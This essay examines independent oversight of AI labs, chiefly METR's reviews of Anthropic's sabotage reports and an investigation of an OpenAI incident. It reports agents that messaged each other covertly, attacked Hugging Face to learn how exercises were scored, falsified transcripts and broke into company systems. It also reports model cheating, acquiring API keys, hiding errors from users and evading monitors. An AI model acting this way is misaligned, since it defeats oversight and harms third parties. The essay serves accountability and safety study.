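In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues observe, almost nobody can prove that the firing was retaliation. SB 53's new protections would probably not have covered her warning, since child safety does not fit its definition of catastrophic risk, though the general law might have protected her if she had reported a suspected crime.

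Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, according to people close to the negotiations, his resignation largely motivated a new bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety.

Giving up money, as Coxon did and Kokotajlo was prepared to do, is good evidence that someone means what they say, but not that they are right. Outsiders can judge the general argument that advanced AI might be catastrophic, but they cannot tell from a resignation whether a company's internal evidence supports it. Senators can find out more, because Congress can demand documents. Ellsberg wished that he and other officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War had told Congress in 1964 and 1965 which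 documents to ask for, while they still had access to them.

### Why employers want confidentiality

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for confidentiality agreements, and the signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that employees should protect trade secrets. AI companies also have to worry about theft. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a proposal to make large military suppliers of AI report how they vet staff and prevent theft of their models. An employee who published the details of a flaw in a model's safeguards could help criminals exploit it.

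Employers also cannot rely on every employee to judge correctly what is safe to publish. When a professor asked Harvard's new students whether they admired what Ellsberg had done, nearly all raised their hands, but very few did when he asked who would hire Ellsberg. Ellsberg found this understandable, because an employer might not agree with his judgement the next time. In a company with thousands of employees, the least cautious one could decide for everybody what to publish, as in the unilateralist's curse.

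These are good reasons to protect technical secrets, but they do not justify a lifelong ban on criticism that reveals no secrets. Measures that protect secrets can also discourage legitimate reports. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could probably work out who sent an anonymous internal complaint, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

The former employee at METR supported a suggestion that might avoid some of these problems. A company would mark certain public promises, such as a commitment to pause development if its models became too dangerous, and employees could anonymously attach public objections to them. Outsiders would not see the confidential evidence, but they would know which promises employees disputed and could ask the company about them.

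## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and their outside review

An AI company can show its confidential reasoning to an outsider it has chosen, rather than wait for an employee to speak out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried this with its risk reports, which set out its argument and evidence about how much danger its models pose. It publishes these reports with some passages removed, but it has let METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, read the full text of two of them and publish a judgement, much as scientists with clearances did in the missile defence dispute of 1969.

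### The pilot report

Anthropic published its first risk report on 28 October 2025 as a rehearsal. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, would require such a written case once its models reached a certain level of ability, which none had yet reached. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they knew of no other leading developer that had published a complete report of this kind. Bowman (2025) wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

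Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as quietly spoiling safety research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen. It gave no numerical probability because its staff did not understand them well enough to agree on one.

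The argument depended on three claims:

- Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long, complicated tasks to carry out an elaborate plan.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning during complicated tasks, even when someone asked it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic's evidence included tests of the model's abilities, more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test, hundreds of hours of conversation between people and the model, automatic checks on how employees used it, and experience with earlier models. Its researchers had also trained models to have hidden faults to see whether auditors would find them.

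Anthropic removed passages that might help someone misuse a model, and commercially sensitive passages with too little public benefit to justify publishing them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the cuts concerned how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing was missing elsewhere.

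Anthropic gave METR's reviewers the redacted passages, sample data from the behavioural tests, internal evidence about the model's abilities, and a review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, employees who look for weaknesses in its safety arguments. It also let them talk to Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version of the model.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked whether each was true. To check Anthropic's answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR had done only one interview by the time the review came out. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview could hardly confirm the whole checklist.

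### A mistake about training

The checklist led to the most important correction. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on this text to argue that Opus 4 could not hide a complicated plan. But if training had penalised the model for writing down harmful intentions, it might have learned to leave them out, which would make innocent-looking text much weaker evidence.

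Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged there that internal miscommunications about the subject "became clear only in response to questions from METR". It had moved away from the practice in newer models, and said that working with METR had helped speed up some of its changes.

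This is a clear case of outside correction. Technical employees across Anthropic could read the unredacted report, but the mistake lasted until someone outside asked for the evidence behind a short answer. It came to light after Anthropic had released the model, but only about two months after the formal review began. Nobody seems to have defended the mistake, so Kantrowitz would have called it an ordinary error. It is less clear what would happen if METR found an error that Anthropic's managers had a strong reason to protect.

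METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1 was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. The reviewers still thought that Opus 4 might manage simple kinds of deceptive reasoning without writing anything down, especially after the training pressure that Anthropic had found. They also thought it might behave well because it recognised a test. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the data used to train later models.

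METR was not very impressed by the exercise with hidden faults either. The faults were broad and easy to trigger, so the auditors' success in finding them did little to show that Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle one.

METR thought Anthropic's redactions struck a reasonable balance, but it asked for a summary of what Anthropic had removed about the differences in ability between Claude models. These were the only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment. Anthropic responded by adding that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Readers still did not get the estimate, and METR could not directly verify it.

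Bowman and colleagues agreed with most of METR's criticisms. METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. The stakes were also low. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* welcomed the report mainly as a precedent, because its conclusion was not very surprising.

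### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic later promised a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold. It published the first, for Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. METR began its official review the next day and published it about a month later, when the public was already using the model.

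In its *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic again called the risk very low but not negligible. It argued that its training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and that its tests had found no evidence of such goals. It thought Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the tests. It also thought the model was too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do serious damage with the company's safeguards in place.

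Anthropic's new evidence included a scan of the exercises used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Opus 4.5 read the code of each exercise and scored it from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage a model to seek power or influence. No exercise scored above 18. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises. A basic human check suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest, which largely satisfied METR.

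METR received the full report, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The public version had five redactions. Anthropic said that it had made four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted all five, judging that disclosure would cost Anthropic something without telling the public much more about the risk. It had a few complaints:

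- One of the four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive.
- The passage removed for public safety also protected Anthropic's operational security, and the label should have mentioned this.
- Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage at little cost.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections. One was that the behavioural tests might not reveal much about a model that could tell it was being tested. METR knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its own tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. If Anthropic's assessment had missed mild faults, it might have missed worse ones, so METR was uncertain about the claim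 that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR added that it would have been less confident in its own conclusion if people had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's agreement therefore depended partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

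Anthropic revised the report, and METR assessed the new version in a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had considered only reinforcement learning as a likely source of dangerous goals, when they might also come from earlier stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not given a clear, testable account of what abilities a model would need for sabotage. The minor issues included two claims Anthropic had made without giving its reasoning. METR's two major objections remained. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version, and advised readers to start with METR's first review, which covered the version it originally received.

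Anthropic had reported results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological issues and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

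Anthropic also settled some of METR's doubts privately, so readers cannot follow the reasoning. Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR thought Anthropic should explain why. METR withdrew this objection after Anthropic gave it some information about the cause, but did not publish the explanation.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR examined the staff survey more closely in its next review, which covered the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report, published in February, was broader, covering several kinds of danger. The R&D section deals with the risk that AI systems doing research by themselves might lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, and concluded that the risk from automated research in any field was very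 low. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work.

METR received the survey questions, information about how Anthropic had followed up with participants, an internal review, and some results of monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. METR had no redactions to judge. Anthropic had summarised some of its private evidence and left out the rest, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more. This kind of withholding is harder to notice than a redaction because nothing marks what is missing.

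In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of science. If METR had relied only on the original report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

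The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The least alarming answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would therefore have been the same whether every employee thought the chance was 40% or 1%.

The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees learned at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The table containing the main question mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted, because of its earlier experiments, that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

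Anthropic had followed up only with the employees whose answers suggested a higher risk. This approach can lower the number of alarming answers but can't raise it, because nobody asks the other employees whether they misunderstood the question. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the employees it contacted hard, but METR had read only summaries of the conversations.

METR also thought the argument had gaps that a better survey would not fill. AI systems might speed up AI research enormously without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while people chose what to study. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an argument for it.

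METR (2026) also found a factual mistake. Five of the 16 employees had at first answered that the model could probably replace a researcher within three months, or already could. After the follow-up, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was that 15 employees thought the chance was below 50% and one had not given a usable answer.

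METR had repeated this mistake, writing in both of its March reviews that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. It had worried that the follow-up might have influenced them, but it had not yet received a detailed account. During its later review, it obtained more information and found the missing answer. Even an independent reviewer with access to secret material can pass on an error if it relies on the company's summary.

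METR shared its criticisms with Anthropic in March and April. It then prepared an updated review, expecting Anthropic to correct the count and restore the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the improvements to the model's tools. The table shows how many issues METR listed before and after the changes to each report. The last two rows are counts of the individual items in METR's reviews.

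| Report | Redacted passages | Significant issues | Minor issues | Factual problem that emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | Several | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 | Training pressure on written reasoning |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 5 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 | Flaws in the SHADE-Arena experiments |
| Automated R&D section | None for METR to judge | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | A missing survey answer |

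### What secret access added

METR could have made most of its objections to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report without secret information. An outsider with enough expertise could have pointed out from the public version that the model might recognise tests, or that a survey of 16 people was weak evidence. METR wrote that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions.

Access mattered more for finding factual errors. Readers of the public reports could not have known that Anthropic had misunderstood its own training process, run a flawed experiment or miscounted a survey answer. METR learned of these errors by asking questions, not by simply reading redacted passages. This suggests that a reviewer who can question staff is much more useful than one who only receives the full document.

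Several things remain beyond the reach of an ordinary reader:

- Anthropic's answers to the 2025 checklist are still confidential, so readers know the questions but not which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.
- Only METR and Anthropic know the details of how training changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR thought that the changes might be too large for the good behaviour of the older model to provide much reassurance about the newer one.
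- METR learned more about Opus 4.6's tendency to acquire API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. It told readers that this tendency had no clear source, but did not publish the details.
- Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure that the company gave METR everything relevant.

The terms of the reviews also limited METR's independence. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic examined each review before publication. Anthropic made no changes in 2025, and METR understood informally that the purpose of the examination was to prevent leaks of confidential information. For the 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication. It did not use the veto, but METR reworded its description of one minor issue in its Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about the changes in training. METR said the rewording did not affect any major conclusion, and that it wanted future agreements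 to allow redactions but no general veto.

Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the 2026 reviews while they were under way. If Anthropic had blocked a review, outsiders might have noticed that it never appeared, but they would not have known why. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, so nobody has seen how the company would respond to a review that rejected its conclusion. Bowman said that METR had no financial ties to Anthropic, but METR still needs the company's cooperation for its reviews.

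### Redactions under the law

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safety or security measures. The European Commission's AI Office receives fuller versions.

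Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions would fit both sets of rules. METR's complaint about the "public safety" label matters more under a rule like California's SB 53, because the public depends on the company's description of what it removed and the law does not require an independent expert to check that description. Redaction rules also do little about evidence that a company never puts in the document, such as most of the private material behind the R&D section.

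### Four companies and one assessor

In early 2026, METR tried a different arrangement and wrote the risk report itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a repost of METR's announcement, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine nonpublic evidence.

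METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its nonpublic evidence METR could disclose in the public report. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, so METR could still publish conclusions it drew from evidence it had to withhold.

METR also stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. This is more useful than a count of redactions, since one missing figure may matter more than several missing pages. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement of what is important. METR also reviewed Anthropic's reports, so a blind spot among its staff could affect all of these documents. A second assessor with different assumptions would probably add more than another review by METR.

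### The August 2026 report

In another risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it did not monitor all of its AI agents' work and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version for an unusual reason, to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. rud.is considered this reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency.

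The reason for the redaction makes sense if the danger is that a future model will learn from the public report how to escape monitoring. In Bostrom's terms, a published list of the weaknesses would be an attention hazard. This is a reason to keep the list off the internet, but Anthropic could still show it to human reviewers it trusts.

The report covered events up to 15 July. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could have requested an external review but had not. thezvi thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

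## What outside investigators of AI labs may publish, 2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports when the models they covered had caused no known disaster. In the summer of 2026, two METR staff members helped investigate an incident at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the software scored the exercises.

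The investigation started an argument about how much outsiders may see inside an AI company and how much of that they may publish. The argument was still going on in December.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July METR proposed a way for independent researchers to investigate such incidents. The Decoder reported that the researchers would first establish which models took part, under what conditions, and how the agents reasoned. They would then look for the cause, for example by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public some basic facts sooner.

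The next day OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, was on contract to METR. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

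The investigators had seven questions to answer. Six concerned the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents had hidden their actions or worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The agreement left out much of what METR had proposed. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation excluded two things OpenAI had reported publicly, that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and that they went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

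On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. It had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in, which could easily miss agents that used the message board for something else. The investigators pointed out such gaps in their reports to OpenAI, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. In total they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

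They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Wijk and colleagues checked whether the transcripts were complete without relying only on OpenAI's word. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's work, so they covered only a little over 90% of the activity. The check would have exposed a large set of missing agents, unless somebody had also removed those agents' messages from the board. Agents had gained control of some of OpenAI's systems by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, so the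 investigators could not rule out that agents had deleted something, though they thought it unlikely.

The extra visits also let the investigators correct a mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. If the investigation had ended after two days, they might well have published a wrong account of how the agents organised themselves.

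### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. The investigators checked samples but admitted that they often had to accept the agents' findings and that some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for some time. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

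One error concerned tampering with transcripts. Some of the agents in the July incident had learned to falsify their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they ran. An automated search found signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but it missed several others, including one by the agent that had set up the message board. The true share is therefore probably higher.

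GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last set came from it, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to judge agents running the same model. They warned that the agents' biases had probably influenced their own impressions. Other researchers could test this by giving the transcripts to a different company's model, but only if OpenAI shared them.

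### What OpenAI took out

The agreement allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name.

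OpenAI's reason for the limit makes some sense, since a rival might train its own model on a large collection of raw reasoning. But a rival would presumably gain very little from another seventy short passages, so the limit does poorly on RAND's test of whether the information would change what an adversary does. The investigators were sometimes unsure what the original words meant, and readers who see only paraphrases cannot judge for themselves.

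OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidential information. In response, Wijk and colleagues corrected some errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but they stood by their conclusions. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting anyone in after an accident. They also wrote that this worry affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. It could have benefited OpenAI without the company asking for anything. Readers can reasonably trust the report's facts, such as the number of agents, more than its tone, because the investigators defended the facts and admitted adjusting the tone.

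### The September pledges

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a 2025 post, it described these tests as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods. But testing a model does not show how a company trained it or what its staff know about its faults. Outsiders can learn more about both as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff.

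In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and that evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", meaning the right to publish findings without the company's approval.

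An evaluator needs both access and editorial independence, and a company can promise one without the other. An evaluator with little access has little to report, even if it can publish anything. If it sees everything but cannot publish it, it may still help the company fix mistakes, but the public has to take the company's word for the result.

That month evaluators published a letter setting out their own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers eventually signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. At the end of September President Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It included independent evaluation among its four safety measures but did not specify how to carry it out, which left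 the companies and their evaluators to settle the terms in private.

### The October negotiations

Reuters described these talks in October, relying mostly on anonymous sources. Two said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One said that by 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have changed in some of its talks.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures they discussed included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would probably reduce leaks. But employees may speak less openly about a fault with a colleague listening, and because few organisations can do this work, the ban would make it harder to compare companies the way METR compared four earlier in the year.

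Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so the account may be accurate about some of them. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. If METR is one of them, this would end the veto Anthropic held over METR's reviews earlier in the year. For new evaluators, however, Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

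OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This practice gives OpenAI considerable control, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential at first. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind AI companies already use, which can bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

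This leads to arguments, according to a person who knew about earlier dealings, because the details a company regards as most valuable are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk. How a company rewards its models during training, for example, is both a commercial secret and a possible cause of misbehaviour.

Anthropic had announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical, because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. Anthropic could insist on approving Faculty's reports if it counts Faculty as a new evaluator.

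### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI was the first of the two to announce detailed arrangements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). The table compares the terms, as far as OpenAI and the assessors have described them.

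| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models secretly work against their developers | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The inner workings of models during training |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | "Deep access", not defined |
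| Interviews | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Unclear |
| What OpenAI may remove | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Right to disclose limits | Yes, including refusals to confirm what staff said | Yes, including refused requests for access | Major redactions, under OpenAI's standard practice | Major redactions, under OpenAI's standard practice |

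Apollo has the most detailed agreement. It will send six people to investigate four claims by OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to undermine their safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to do so when used inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI had reason to worry because, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it had found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for later versions to hide errors from users.

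Apollo will be able to test versions of a model saved at different points in training and see its written reasoning and the rewards it received. But OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted by thezvi. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records. If it found no records either way and OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's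 account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something relevant to its conclusion about monitoring.

One argument for this rule is that an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information. In 2025, Anthropic's staff gave METR a wrong answer about training that was corrected only after further questions. But under the rule, OpenAI also learns which of its employees' remarks Apollo considers important.

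Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest about refused requests for access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can ask for more access at any time and that OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce's report will list what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

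The agreement also forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In the last set of transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, 1,074 of the 1,196 came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Under the same rule, the investigators of that incident could have published almost nothing about the main model involved.

Transluce will send its full findings, including these results, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also complain to the committee about redactions or access, but the committee is part of the OpenAI group, and outsiders will not see what it receives.

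METR's assessment covers one training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who plan to use its findings to debug models. thezvi thought this looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may find useful things, but its work should not count as an independent check on OpenAI.

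### How a notice of missing evidence helps the reader

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

Suppose that assessors report finding no serious problem at a number of companies. In 80% of these cases the company showed them everything important, and the conclusion is wrong 5% of the time. In the other 20% the company withheld something important, and the conclusion is wrong 30% of the time. Readers who cannot tell which reports lacked evidence should expect any one of them to have a 10% chance of being wrong. If assessors always disclose when something important was withheld, readers can put the chance of error at 30% for a report with such a notice and 5% for a report without one, even though they never see the secret evidence.

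A notice also discourages the company from withholding information, because readers will trust a reassuring report less if it carries one. OpenAI might then release a figure it would otherwise have removed.

Assessors can report missing evidence only if they know it exists or can tell that there is a gap. The Hugging Face investigators could show that their first transcripts were incomplete because they had a message board to compare them with. Readers also can't tell from a notice whether the missing evidence would have been reassuring or alarming. If a company withheld something important from every assessor, every report would carry a notice, so notices would not help readers tell better reports from worse ones.

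A company could also object to the wording of a notice, since describing what is missing may reveal it. Wijk and colleagues tried to agree with OpenAI on a description of each redaction. The statement at the top of the report was meant to disclose whether OpenAI had also removed something important that they could not agree how to describe, so that readers would at least know something was missing.

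### The critics

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

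Von Arx wanted interviews mainly because employees tell an investigator what she has missed. It therefore matters who starts the conversation. Suppose that three of a company's 300 researchers know about a serious fault, and that the company lets assessors interview 20 people. Even if it chose the 20 at random, the chance of including any of the three would be only about 19%. Letting the three approach the assessors privately would help much more. But at OpenAI, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell the company before they discuss anything substantial.

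Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside assessors. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. All three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. thezvi pointed out that, whether or not the firings were justified, they could discourage others from talking to assessors. Staff confidentiality agreements cause the same problem, and a contract between OpenAI and an assessor does not remove it.

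Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was trying to abandon quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public pledge. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

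In October, METR had proposed giving outside researchers access to code and computing systems "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones, so they could run their own experiments on unreleased models. It had also proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

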